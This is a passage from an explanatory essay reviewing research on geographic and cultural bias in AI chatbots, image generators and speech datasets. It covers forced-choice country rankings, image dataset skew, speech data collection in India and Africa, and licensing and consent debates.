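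The Pew Research Center tested AI-simulated survey respondents in the United States against its own polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that they estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they tended to exaggerate differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. The model in Durmus's study made the same kind of mistake about Russians.

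Simulating more people does not correct such errors, because every simulated respondent comes from the same model. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about three points. A table of answers from 1,000 simulated Russians might show the same margin, but the model's estimate for the question about unmarried sex was off by 43 points.

Pew tested the method in a country with plenty of English text and frequent polls. Simulated respondents are most tempting where interviews are difficult or expensive, which is also where researchers are least likely to have a recent poll to check them against. The latest wave of the World Values Survey covers about a third of the world's countries. For many of the others, simulated responses could easily become the only survey data anyone has.

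## How ChatGPT ranks countries and how image generators picture them

A chatbot that has to say which country has smarter people will name one. Polls cannot settle that question, though they can show that a model has misjudged what Russians think about sex outside marriage. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) collected and mapped millions of such chatbot answers about countries. Their title adapts "the male gaze", a feminist term for showing women as objects of male desire. They argue that AI systems portray places from a similarly one-sided viewpoint, that of the rich and mostly Western places that produced the training data, and that this cannot be fully corrected.

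### Twenty million forced choices

Between March and May 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, 20.3 million questions through the company's programming interface instead of the ChatGPT website. Each question named two places, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" In a separate instruction, the researchers told the model to answer with only the name and ended with "You have to pick one."

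Some of the 311 comparisons had fairly clear measures, such as which country has the fastest-growing tech sector, while others were vague or insulting, such as which has better vibes or smellier people. The model compared every pair of 197 countries twice, once in each order, which took 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions per comparison. About 12 million of the questions compared countries, and the rest compared states, cities and neighbourhoods in the United States, Britain and Brazil.

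A country gained a point if the model chose it over its rival in both orders, lost a point if the model chose it in neither, and scored zero if the results were split. Totals could range from −196 to 196. Asking in both orders was necessary because, in early tests, the model always picked the first-named country for some comparisons. Under this rule, every country scores zero on such a comparison.

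ChatGPT's answers to "where are people smarter" put all high-income countries in the top group, along with China, India and some other emerging economies. Most African countries were in the bottom group, and Chad came last. Tunisia and South Africa were the only African countries above the middle. Within London, New York and Rio de Janeiro, the model's answers tended to rate people as more beautiful in neighbourhoods with more white or affluent residents.

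Kerche and colleagues explain the rankings by five overlapping biases.

| Bias | Proposed cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Some places have little text online, especially in English | France ranks first for bread, and sub-Saharan Africa ranks low despite breads such as kisra |
| Pattern | The model repeats words that often occur together | Rich countries rank as smarter because phrases like "smart Finns" are common |
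| Averaging | Many sources shrink to one popular story | Iran ranks first for poetry because of Rumi and Hafez |
| Trope | Mild stereotypes pass through safety filters | Costa Rica, known for the slogan "pura vida", has the best vibes |
| Proxy | Something countable stands in for a quality | The United States and Israel rank high for entrepreneurial spirit because start-up funding is well documented |

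These explanations are plausible, but the study does not test them. The researchers based them on the maps and earlier work on bias. They could not inspect GPT-4o-mini's training data, and they left comparisons between the rankings and other statistics for later papers. Their figure of 93% for the share of English in the training data is for an earlier GPT model.

The five biases can also explain opposite results. Persian-language data and material on Western Sahara are both scarce, but ChatGPT ranks Iran first for poetry and Western Sahara last for musicians. Kerche and colleagues attribute both results to averaging. A better test would count how much text mentions each country, use those counts to predict the ranking for a new question, and then ask the model that question.

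### What a one-word answer leaves out

About 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. Ties and refusals were most common for insulting questions about stupidity, ugliness or laziness, and least common for questions about safety, corruption or political stability. The researchers suspect that training on human feedback taught the model to avoid insulting people but not to avoid judging whole societies.

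A one-word answer also hides how strongly the model favours one country. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 0.1. If the model gives one country a probability p and its rival 1 − p, a temperature T changes the chance of the first answer to:

chance = p^(1/T) ÷ (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At a temperature of 0.1, a 60% preference for Germany becomes a 98% chance of the answer "Germany". The model gave the same answer 97% of the time when the researchers repeated a question, but even a mild preference would produce that consistency at this setting. Chad could therefore have ranked last because the model slightly preferred the other country in many comparisons.

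The model's choices were also not always consistent. It could rank country A above B and B above C, but not A above C. The finished ranking therefore depends partly on the scoring rule, and the model does not contain a list of countries by intelligence.

ChatGPT's users usually see longer answers. When the researchers asked the website for the best country in the world, it listed several criteria and several candidates. All the candidates were high-income countries, and most were Western. In *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (Axios, 2026), a ChatGPT spokesperson said that forced choices and older models do not reflect typical use or how current models behave.

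That is a fair criticism of the method, but studies with freer questions also find a skew. *Location Not Found* (2026) put open-ended questions to 32 models. American answers made up 26% of its dataset but 50% of the models' responses. The excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) used more than 2,000 realistic questions about commerce and culture, and found that GPT and Gemini markedly favoured American brands and other entities, while the Chinese model DeepSeek was more balanced. Neither study included questions about where people are smarter, so they are better evidence for a general skew than for any particular map.

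Kerche and colleagues asked all their questions in English, which may matter less than one would expect. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) mapped how models judged countries in English, Russian and Chinese, and the three maps were largely alike. But all three languages have plenty of text online, so the result may not hold for languages with less, such as Hausa or Quechua.

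### The same questions inside a task

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026) repeated part of the audit on five newer or larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. It used six questions and 15 countries, eight in the Majority World. The models answered each question both on its own and as part of a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. They could reason briefly before choosing.

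On the four subjective questions, Claude, the French model Mistral and the Chinese model Qwen all leaned towards the Majority World countries. Changing the task could move the gap between the two groups of countries by an average of 1.9 places out of 15 on subjective questions, but by only 0.4 on the two factual ones (democracy and life expectancy). Compared with its own average, every model favoured the richer group more when the question stood alone, and favoured the Majority World more in the video script. Kerche and colleagues asked only the bare question, so their results may show GPT-4o-mini near its most pro-Western.

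The retest is weaker evidence against the original maps than it looks. Its subjective questions were about vibes, beauty, coolness and interesting culture, and Costa Rica had already ranked first for vibes in the original audit. A model that rates Peru's culture as interesting can still rank Peruvians low for intelligence, but Trhlik and colleagues did not ask about intelligence. They also included only two countries from sub-Saharan Africa, Kenya and Nigeria, and did not test any OpenAI model.

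### Whether the bias can be corrected

Kerche and colleagues call bias "not a correctable anomaly but an intrinsic feature of generative AI". Rich countries have documented themselves for centuries, so collecting more of the existing record will reproduce the imbalance. The researchers recommend changes, such as reporting a model's performance by region and paying to digitise neglected local archives, but expect these at best to reduce the harm. In a press release, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), two of the researchers, Kerche and Graham, say more mildly that these biases are not errors that can "simply be corrected".

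The milder claim is easier to defend, because an audit of essentially one model over three months cannot show what later training could change, and other evidence suggests that it can change a good deal. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave ten models 100 prompts that offered no sensible basis for a choice, such as whether to interview a candidate from India or one from Britain. GPT-3.5 picked a side 95 times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25 times. The study ran each prompt only once, in mid-2024, and did not count which regions the models favoured, so a model that always picked India would get the same score as one that always picked Britain. Still, the nearly fourfold difference shows that a model does not have to pick a side when asked.

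Declining to answer doesn't remove the associations the model has learned, and they may still appear in a story or a travel plan. For some questions, though, declining is the only possible correction. There is no true ranking of countries by how smart or smelly their people are, so better data could not make the model's ranking accurate. By contrast, more text about Sudanese baking could give a model better grounds for comparing it with French baking, even if people still disagreed about which is better.

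### Where the training pictures come from

Researchers can examine the data behind some image generators because several of the largest datasets are public. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) examines three datasets of web pictures with English captions: Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp1B and Conceptual Captions. For each of 20 common subjects, including houses, kitchens, cars and wedding dresses, the researchers sampled up to a million captions from each dataset.

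Web pictures seldom carry reliable location data, so the team worked from the captions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out place names. A program then looked these up in a database of places, and Gemini used the matches and the rest of the caption to choose a country. It had to distinguish, for example, Cambridge in England from Cambridge in Massachusetts, and Buffalo the city from the animal. Finally, a classifier removed pictures that did not show the subject, since a caption that mentions a house may belong to a portrait of the people inside.

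On 5,000 captions the researchers labelled by hand, the method found 93% of the countries, and 91% of its answers were right. It did about as well on sentences about ten countries with small economies, including Botswana and Tajikistan, so errors in reading place names are unlikely to explain the skew.

Of the pictures whose captions name a place, 48% came from the United States, Britain and Canada, 3.8% from Africa and 1.8% from South America. These shares leave out the 55–58% of captions that name no place, a figure that rises to over 80% for kitchens and living rooms. An estate agent in Ohio has little reason to write "American kitchen", so the true American share could well be higher, but nobody has measured it.

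A country's share of the pictures correlated strongly with its gross domestic product, or GDP (0.82 on average across the three collections). Basu, Bahl and colleagues conclude that wealthier countries appear more often, but they used the size of the whole economy, which is large in India and small in Luxembourg. In Re-LAION2B-en, the correlation with income per person was only 0.22. For pictures of houses, even the correlation with GDP was weak, at 0.28.

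For eight subjects, including houses, cars and hotels, the team could compare the pictures with figures from sources such as the United Nations on where these things actually are. They counted a country as underrepresented if its share of the pictures was less than two thirds of its real share. By this standard, an average of 34% of countries were underrepresented in Re-LAION2B-en, rising to 47.5% for pictures of houses. Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often underrepresented, while the United States was consistently overrepresented.

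South America's share depended heavily on caption language. It was 26.4% among Spanish captions, so a developer who trains only on English captions discards many of the available pictures of the continent.

### Realistic pictures with little variety

To see how such data affects a generator's output, the team tested Stable Diffusion v1.3, an early model whose training pictures all came from the English LAION collection. They generated 250 pictures for each combination of subject and country, with prompts such as "photo of a house in Nigeria", and compared them with real pictures from the dataset by measuring precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated pictures that closely resemble at least one real picture. Recall is the share of real pictures that closely resemble at least one generated picture.

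Suppose a country's real photographs show 40 flats, 30 brick houses and 30 mud huts, and an image generator makes 100 convincing pictures of mud huts. Its precision is 100%, because every picture resembles a real photograph, but its recall is 30%, because the pictures cover only the 30 photographs of mud huts. Stable Diffusion had moderate to high precision and close to zero recall.

Recall was low on every continent, so a shortage of African pictures cannot be the whole cause. The generator made cars in India look old and battered, although the real pictures of Indian cars in the dataset varied widely, so more photographs of India might not have helped much.

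In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) found related problems in four generators newer than Stable Diffusion v1.3. They used three later versions of Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1-dev to make 160,000 pictures of ten subjects in 16 countries. Gemini then answered questions about each picture, such as what kind of road it showed, and scored it from 1 to 5 for affluence and for how well maintained the object looked.

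India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31 for affluence, compared with 3.53 for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Among the pictures of cars, 77% of those set in Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of those set in the United States had a paved one. Of the Egyptian houses generated by one version of Stable Diffusion, 99% were made of stone.

The team measured variety with a score that depends on how evenly the answers are spread:

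diversity = (e^H − 1) ÷ (number of possible answers − 1)

H is the entropy of the answers, calculated with natural logarithms. With five levels of affluence, the score is 0 if every picture gets the same level and 1 if all five are equally common. If half the pictures get one level and half get another, e^H is 2 and the score is (2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.25. The generators averaged about 0.35 for affluence, which is equivalent to spreading the pictures evenly over only about 2.4 of the five levels.

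FLUX.1 mostly avoided making India and Nigeria look poor by making nearly everything look polished. Its pictures averaged 4.73 out of 5 for maintenance, with a diversity score of just 0.15. A charity worker who needs a picture of an ordinary village school would get one that looks newly built, though someone who wants fewer battered Indian cars might welcome the polish. Overall variety tended to be lower in the newer models.

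### Can Gemini judge affluence fairly?

Gemini also learned from large amounts of web data, so it may share the generators' associations. If it learned to associate Nigerian streets with poverty, it could score an image of a prosperous Nigerian house too low, and the researchers would blame the generator.

To check Gemini's scores, Basu, Singh and colleagues asked people from 14 of the countries to rate 40 pictures of their own country. Their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.76 for affluence and 0.69 for maintenance. No raters were available for the other two countries, Nigeria and Turkey, so local people did not check the scores for one of the three countries that scored poorest.

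Correlation also can't show whether Gemini rates a country's pictures as poorer-looking than local people do. If Indians rate three pictures 2, 3 and 4, and Gemini rates them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect even though Gemini makes India look a full point poorer. The poor-looking and rich-looking groups differed by only 1.2 points, so an error of that kind could account for most of the gap. Comparing Gemini's average score for each country with the local raters' average would reveal such an error.

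The road surfaces are better evidence, because recognising gravel takes less judgement than recognising affluence. On questions about backgrounds, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators 85% of the time. But there is no baseline for the 77%, because the study did not estimate how often dirt roads would appear in a fair sample of Nigerian photographs, and Nigeria does have more unpaved roads than the United States.

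For variety, the team had a reference in GeoDE, a collection of photographs requested from people around the world, and ran the same questions on it. Real objects scored 0.60 for variety in appearance, against 0.44 for generated ones, and 0.61 for maintenance, against an average of 0.34 for the generators. The finding that generated pictures are too uniform is therefore more secure than the finding about how poor they make each country look.

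### Stories about Nompilo and Schalk

A name alone can bring out similar associations in text. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot to complete two stories about a South African character, one about getting out of bed and the other about collecting a matric certificate, South Africa's school-leaving qualification. They used 12 names associated with different racial groups and genders, which produced 96 stories.

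Characters with Black African names tended to live in townships or on the edge of town, worry about money, and have families that had made sacrifices for them. Mthokozisi Sithole has a notebook of goals "that sometimes felt impossibly big". Schalk, whose name suggests a white Afrikaner man, has a timetable for the coming year and plans to join the engineering society. In Grok's version he already has a full bursary. McKenna and Tshuma object that the stories give Black characters hardships to overcome and white characters plans to carry out, though they describe most of the characters as sympathetic and do not find the stories openly racist.

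The two researchers also asked the chatbots four questions about economic development, such as how African countries can achieve it. One of the 16 answers mentioned Dambisa Moyo, a critic of aid, but none mentioned the economist Samir Amin or Walter Rodney, who argued that colonial extraction had caused underdevelopment. A student could easily miss these omissions because the answers were otherwise competent.

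The study is small, and McKenna and Tshuma call their findings suggestive rather than definitive. They interpreted the stories themselves and did not count how many characters of each group had a bursary or a missing father. Only some of the names included a surname, which could also have affected the stories. Context clearly affected them. When McKenna entered her own name, "Sioux McKenna", without logging in, ChatGPT put the character in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When she was logged in, the character became a South African researcher drinking rooibos tea. A straightforward next step would be to run each name hundreds of times and have people score the stories with the names hidden.

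### Guessing where a user lives

Similar assumptions can affect what a system infers about the person using it. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) used the complete ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated for research. They removed messages in which people plainly stated details such as their age, gender, religion or ethnicity. They then had Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, guess each person's age group, gender and country from the rest. They could check the guesses against what the donors had reported about themselves.

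| Country | Users | Share whose country Llama guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| India | 456 | 95% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |

The model's explanations for its mistakes often cited the user's technical skill as a sign of living in the West, or fluent English as a sign of being American. The second mistake did not affect Brazilians, because they wrote in Portuguese. Llama also misclassified nearly half of the women as men and did not correctly identify the age group of any of the 59 users over 45.

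Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that the model mistook roughly a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis for Americans or Britons. Their tables do not support this. Those shares would be about 140 people, but the model guessed the US or Britain only 113 times for the whole group. According to the tables, it also wrongly placed about 60 other users in India. The model therefore underestimated how many of its users were Pakistani or Nigerian, but it did not always mistake them for Westerners.

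This was another forced choice, because the prompt required a country and did not offer "unknown" as an answer. Llama is also a different model from ChatGPT, and the study does not show that OpenAI profiles its users in this way. But companies are starting to put advertising in chatbots, and an advertiser would have a reason to make such guesses. A software engineer in Lahore whom a system has labeled "United States" might then see the wrong job offers without knowing that the system had guessed their country.

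### Do people believe these portrayals?

Kerche and colleagues warn that such outputs shape what people think about places, and therefore their decisions about travel, hiring and investment. Few experiments seem to have tested this. Their study and the studies of images and names measured the models' outputs, not people's reactions to them.

The most closely related experiments deal with other subjects. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) used three questionnaires with about 120 people. Two contained statements about gender, half of them from Google's autocomplete, and the third contained outdated beliefs from various fields. The researchers told some participants that AI had produced some of the statements. In interviews for *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), participants often preferred pictures that felt familiar or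 looked good, even when these matched the request less well. That gives some reason to worry about a stereotyped picture of Nigeria, since a viewer who has never been there may find a dirt road more familiar than a motorway in Lagos.

The audit's rankings are also reaching the public. The researchers' website invites people to see how ChatGPT ranks their own country or city, and Axios told readers in Chicago that ChatGPT "thinks" only 12 of the 91 American cities are smellier than theirs. The article was light-hearted and quoted the company's objection, but it did not explain that the model had been required to pick a city each time.

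*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used a design that would suit the question. Participants in the United States rated how likely a claim was to be true, from 0 to 100%, before and after reading an AI's response. Researchers could do the same with claims about safety in Ghana or schools in Pakistan, giving some participants a one-word verdict and others the longer, hedged answer that ChatGPT normally provides. Asking again a month later would show whether any change had lasted.

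## Collecting language data with the people who speak the language

Text and pictures on the web mostly come from people who were already online. One remedy is to go to speakers of underrepresented languages and record them. On 21 September 2026, 60 organisations convened by the Gates Foundation promised to do more of this. They aim for an estimated 3.4 billion people to be able to use AI "in their own language and voice" within five years.

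The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists the signatories, which include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, the World Bank, Senegal's digital ministry and many African and Indian language groups. Meta and the Chinese AI companies are not on the list. The signatories agreed to work on openly licensed data, benchmarks to track progress, tools built from the data, and practices that protect privacy, consent and "data sovereignty" (a community's control over its own data).

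The coalition's joint commitment, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, does not specify a sum of money, a list of languages or a test for when a model works well enough in one of them. The members plan to settle the coalition's governance over the coming year. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, reports that a secretariat will track each member's promises and that the foundation may encourage members to fill gaps.

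The lack of a test matters because developers can easily claim to support a language. The Center for Global Development's *A Roadmap for AI That Speaks the World's Languages* notes that Meta claims its speech recognition covers 1,600 languages, but that such figures have not led to reliable performance in local communities.

Pollard also retells a warning from another Gates Foundation report. A pregnant woman in Malawi says that her "water has broken", and a model translates this word for word as "thrown away water". A nurse who reads that may not realise that labour has begun. This can happen even if the model recognises every word correctly. To prevent it, developers need recordings, accurate transcripts and someone who knows both languages to supply the meaning. The large collections in India, Kenya and South Africa mainly provide recordings and transcripts.

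### Describing pictures in India

Project Vaani is a collaboration between the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore and Google, which funds it. The team started from a list of districts and recorded whatever people there spoke at home, whereas earlier Indian collections mostly started with official languages.

*VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how local coordinators signed up at least 800 people in most districts and checked identity documents to confirm that they came from the area. Each person looked at photographs on a phone, many taken in the same district, and said whatever came to mind. Pictures suit people who cannot read and languages that people rarely write. No one could contribute more than 15 minutes, and the average was about 12.

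Three contractors managed the recording and hired transcribers from the same district as the speakers. Local checkers listened to a sample and answered questions such as whether the speaker sounded like someone from their district. If they found too many faults in a batch, the team sent it back.

The project has collected 31,255 hours of speech from 158,441 people, with transcripts for 2,043 hours. It covers 165 of India's roughly 800 districts. Google aims to collect more than 150,000 hours in total and cover every district, so the project has reached about a fifth of its target for both hours and districts.

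The team counts 105 languages, but Hindi makes up nearly half of the audio, and 57 of the languages have less than ten hours each, including Kuki, which has about two minutes. The team also asked for an even spread of ages from 20 to 70, but 61% of the speakers were between 20 and 30.

### What the recordings changed

Researchers measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

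If someone says "my goat is sick" and the model writes "my coat is sick today", it has made two errors, one wrong word and one added word. The speaker said four words, so the error rate is 50%. A model that wrote nothing would have an error rate of 100%. The rate can exceed 100% because a model that cannot transcribe a language may write long strings of invented words.

Some of the Vaani researchers tested how much local recordings help. They trained copies of Whisper-small, a speech model from OpenAI, on up to 12 hours of speech from a single district, then tested each copy there and in other districts where people speak the same language. The averages come from *A study on the impact of region specific data* (Basu, J and colleagues, 2026).

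| Language | Before training | After training, same district | After training, other districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 134% | 34% | 39% |
| Bengali | 307% | 50% | 51% |
| Chhattisgarhi | 145% | 54% | 61% |
| Maithili | 162% | 65% | 75% |
| Kannada | 166% | 90% | 94% |

The gains look larger than they are because the starting error rates were all worse than that of an empty transcript. The model was still nearly useless for Kannada after training, though a different model brought the error rate down to 62%. Errors tended to rise with distance from the training district, but only weakly. For these five languages, most of the benefit came from having any local recordings at all, which is a reason to record a neglected language in one place before recording Hindi in every district.

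Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026) made a more demanding comparison in *SraVaani 1.0*. They trained a model on Vaani and other public Indian datasets and compared it with three systems that people already use, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

| Language | SraVaani | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Maithili | 27.5% | 50.0% |
| Bhojpuri | 34.8% | 45.0% |
| Garo | 9.5% | 69.4% |
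| Chakma | 51.2% | 104.4% |
| Nyishi | 93.9% | 90.7% |

The new model, SraVaani, made little difference in Hindi, which already had plenty of data. It did much better than Gemini in Garo, a language of north-eastern India, though Google does not claim that Gemini supports Garo. For the 32 languages that had at least six minutes of test speech and that none of the three existing systems officially supports, SraVaani's median error rate was about 51%, which means it would typically get about half of a speaker's words wrong.

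The amount of data does not explain all of this. Vaani has about 47 hours of transcribed Garo and 50 of Chakma, yet the error rate is five times as high for Chakma. Spelling may be part of the reason. The Vaani team gives Chakma as an example of an "unscripted" language, so two transcribers could easily write the same word differently, and the scoring counts every variant as an error.

The researchers warn that their training and test recordings come from the same project, with similar speakers, phones and pictures. For 44 languages, Vaani provides both the training data and the only public test, and nobody has yet checked the results independently.

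### African Next Voices

African Next Voices is a group of speech collections in Kenya, South Africa, Nigeria and Mali, with funding from the Gates Foundation. Its Kenyan teams recorded about 3,000 hours in Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,677 speakers, recruited through respected local people. In about a fifth of the recordings, people read sentences aloud. In the rest, they answered questions or described pictures, often about farming. Native speakers transcribed the unscripted recordings and marked words from other languages, and a second group checked the transcripts.

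Speakers earned 2,000 shillings, about $16, for each hour of speech that passed the checks. In the project's trials, an hour of recording produced about 350 sentences, but an hour of approved speech needed 800 to 1,000. At that rate, someone reading sentences would have worked more than two hours to earn the $16, or roughly $6 or $7 an hour. The researchers say their rates were above Kenya's minimum wage.

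The recording app often failed on older, cheaper phones, and 64% of the speakers had been to college or university. Wanzare and colleagues do not report training a model on the data, so their paper does not compare error rates before and after such training.

*Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025), by a South African team, describes about 3,000 hours of recorded speech from some 2,350 people in seven languages, including isiZulu, isiXhosa and Setswana. Meta helped fund the work. Most people recorded themselves at home. For the unscripted part, small teams of native speakers wrote the questions directly in each language, such as "What is your favourite fruit, and why?" Trained annotators transcribed the answers, and the language teams reviewed the recordings.

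Training on this data cut the error rate of a larger Whisper model from 223% to 13% in Setswana, and from 190% to 12% in Xitsonga. The first hours helped most. In isiXhosa, the error rate was about 40% after training on 50 hours, 26% after 150 and 24% after 250. In Tshivenda, the last 100 hours made no difference. A funder who can pay for 250 hours might therefore do more good by splitting them between two languages than by using them all for one.

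Marivate and colleagues also compared their collection with NCHLT, an older South African one that contains only people reading aloud. A model trained on the new recordings had an error rate of 24% on similar speech and 29% on the older recordings. A model trained on the older recordings had an error rate of 14% on similar speech but 71% on the new recordings. Another team made NCHLT independently, so the comparison is an outside check and good evidence that models trained on read speech perform poorly on ordinary talk, although the older data still gave better results for people reading aloud.

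### Collections closer to the community

Mostly local people ran these projects, but a foundation or company outside the community paid for the work. Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, began instead with volunteers who wanted tools for languages they spoke. It now depends on some of the same funders. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) records a grant of just under $5 million over 40 months to develop language tools for a billion people, or about half a cent per person.

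Masakhane's language hub has also joined the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Microsoft in a funding programme called LINGUA Africa. According to Microsoft, the programme chose 26 projects covering more than 50 African languages, dialects and sign languages. This gives African researchers a say in what gets funded, but a list of projects doesn't measure how much better models have become at understanding those languages.

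Small groups can also make their own datasets. *Building African Voices* (2022) provided instructions that let people with little experience create a synthetic voice for their language. One of the project's languages was Suba, which has no standard spelling. After each recording, the team changed the text to match what the speaker had said.

Another example is ViXSD, which Marivate and colleagues describe as a community-led dataset in one South African language. It has nine hours of speech from eight people. The dataset shows that a community can collect and license its own recordings, but the isiXhosa results suggest that an accurate speech recogniser needs considerably more recorded speech.

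### Who profits from an open recording

Vaani and the Kenyan and South African collections all use the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY), which lets anyone copy, change and sell the material if they credit its creators and say what they changed. Since the speakers are anonymous, the credit goes to the researchers.

The objection is that companies will gain far more than the people whose voices they use. At $16 an hour, the Kenyan speakers earned about $48,000 in total, or roughly $10 each. A technology company can now build a commercial product from all 3,000 hours without paying them anything more. The Vaani paper describes when contractors get paid for a batch, but not what the speakers received.

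This is still better than scraping, which means copying material from websites without asking. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs a data-sharing platform called Mozilla Data Collective, told Pollard that scraping was the "original sin" of many AI tools. The Kenyan speakers at least agreed to take part and knew what they would be paid. But a person who agrees to a recording for $10 may not foresee what a company will do with it in ten years.

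Researchers have written new licences to answer this objection, including the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL). Marivate and colleagues describe NOODL as distinguishing users in Africa and other developing countries from users elsewhere, so that the terms for sharing benefits can differ. Anyone who adapts the data must share the adapted version within the region. A start-up in Nairobi could use a set of recordings on easier terms than a company in California, which might have to give something back. The Esethu licence, which covers ViXSD, puts the income from licensing into new data and local jobs.

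In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Under this licence, it looks after Māori-language recordings for the people they came from and does not treat them as property to sell. This approach prioritises the community's continuing control over making the data available to more developers.

These licences have drawbacks. If a company's lawyers avoid a dataset because of its unusual terms, the company's models will keep making errors with the language of the people who contributed to it. Restrictions can also shut out the researchers they are meant to help. Marivate and colleagues note that people in poorer countries already struggle to access restricted data. The SraVaani model is a good argument for openness. A team in Bangalore could build it because 24 speech datasets were public, and it now recognises Garo far better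 than Gemini 3 Flash does.

Marivate and colleagues chose CC BY for their own recordings, though they wrote that the choice "underscores the shortcomings of standard licenses" for African languages. They added a statement restricting uses such as voice cloning. The Kenyan team similarly forbids using its data for surveillance, discrimination or exploitation, and asks users to fill in a request form. These conditions may achieve little, because CC BY allows use for any purpose and lets anyone who has the files pass them on.

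The coalition faces the same conflict. Its members promise data that "every builder can draw on using open licenses", and they promise to protect data sovereignty. NOODL does not easily fit the promise of openness, because it treats builders differently depending on where they are. CC BY does little to protect sovereignty, because a community that has released its recordings under it cannot later withdraw permission from a company that follows its terms. The members could let each community choose between the two kinds of licence, but some data would then not be open to everyone.

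### Someone still chooses the dialect

Even with consent and fair pay, people have to decide what counts as correct. In Mali, the African Next Voices team recorded about 423 hours of Bambara from 512 people. It limited the accents to those of the south, near the capital, to keep the data uniform and make training simpler. *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) acknowledges that a truly representative collection would include regional accents and speech that mixes languages.

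The Kenyan team preferred the dialects used on radio and in the news, because more people understand them. All its Somali recordings are in one dialect, the basis of standard written Somali. Of its Maasai recordings, 97% are in the main dialect and 3% are in Samburu. A "Maasai" speech recogniser may work badly for a Samburu speaker, although its developers can truthfully say that it covers Maasai.

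Transcribers make similar choices with each sentence. Under the Vaani guidelines, they must not correct a speaker's grammar, but if someone mispronounces a word, they must write it as spoken and then add the correct spelling. This is easy with the guidelines' English example, "renumeration" for "remuneration". In a language without a dictionary, the transcriber has to decide whether an unfamiliar form is a mistake or a regional pronunciation.

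People who later use a collection can also remove what its collectors took care to include. Vaani's speakers talked as they do at home, where many people mix languages. When Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues prepared transcripts for training SraVaani, they removed the ones that mixed languages or scripts, so the model had no transcribed examples of this common way of speaking.

A reference answer can also be wrong. Some of the sentences that South African speakers read aloud came from web text, and a few that should have been in isiZulu were in English. In one case the speaker translated part of the sentence while reading and said the Zulu word "ekhombisa" instead of "which shows". The model transcribed the Zulu word correctly, but the scoring counted it as an error. Marivate and colleagues found this by reading the individual errors. Someone has to do this in every language, because an error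 rate doesn't show when the reference answer is wrong.

### The case for collecting anyway

People who build these datasets can reply that a language can have a standard imposed on it even if nobody collects new data. Wanzare and colleagues point out that more than 50 Kenyan languages have no public digital resources, and that some of the existing open speech data for African languages comes from Bible readings. Scripture then becomes the standard by default, as it can in web text. A collection from southern Mali is narrow, but its makers have disclosed this, and others can add data from the north.

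The South African results support this reply. Recognition for seven languages improved from unusable or poor to a level that could help in a clinic or on a farm, without agreement on every question of spelling. Mark Suzman, who runs the Gates Foundation, told Pollard that he would want to build these datasets even if AI made no further progress.

The reply is weaker in the Malawian woman's case. More hours of speech will help a model recognize what she says, but only a test of whether a nurse understands the translation would show that it is safe. In its statement on joining, the Coalition on Digital Impact, one of the signatories, asks developers to test their systems on low-resource languages (CODI). Speakers of those languages would have to write the tests and judge the answers, preferably people who had not made the training data.

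The reply also leaves out people who do not want to take part. In Kenya, many recruits were uneasy about giving their identity numbers and suspicious of the project's intentions. The team persuaded some of them with the help of people the recruits trusted, and each speaker could refuse. But the language also belongs to people who did not agree to be recorded. Recordings of a few hundred consenting speakers are enough to train a model that can imitate or transcribe everyone else, including neighbours and elders who would have refused.

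A community might reasonably choose to keep some stories or ceremonies out of such a model, or to build its own model first. The coalition's target makes that awkward, because everyone who speaks an underrepresented language counts towards the 3.4 billion. If its members want to respect the consent of communities as well as individuals, they will need a way to record a refusal without counting it as a failure.

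## Requiring developers to show whom their data represents

The Gates Foundation's coalition relies on promises, whereas Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires the developers of some AI systems to use data that represent the people those systems are for, and to check the data for gaps. This requirement does not apply yet, and it may do little for people outside Europe when it does.

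### What Article 10 requires

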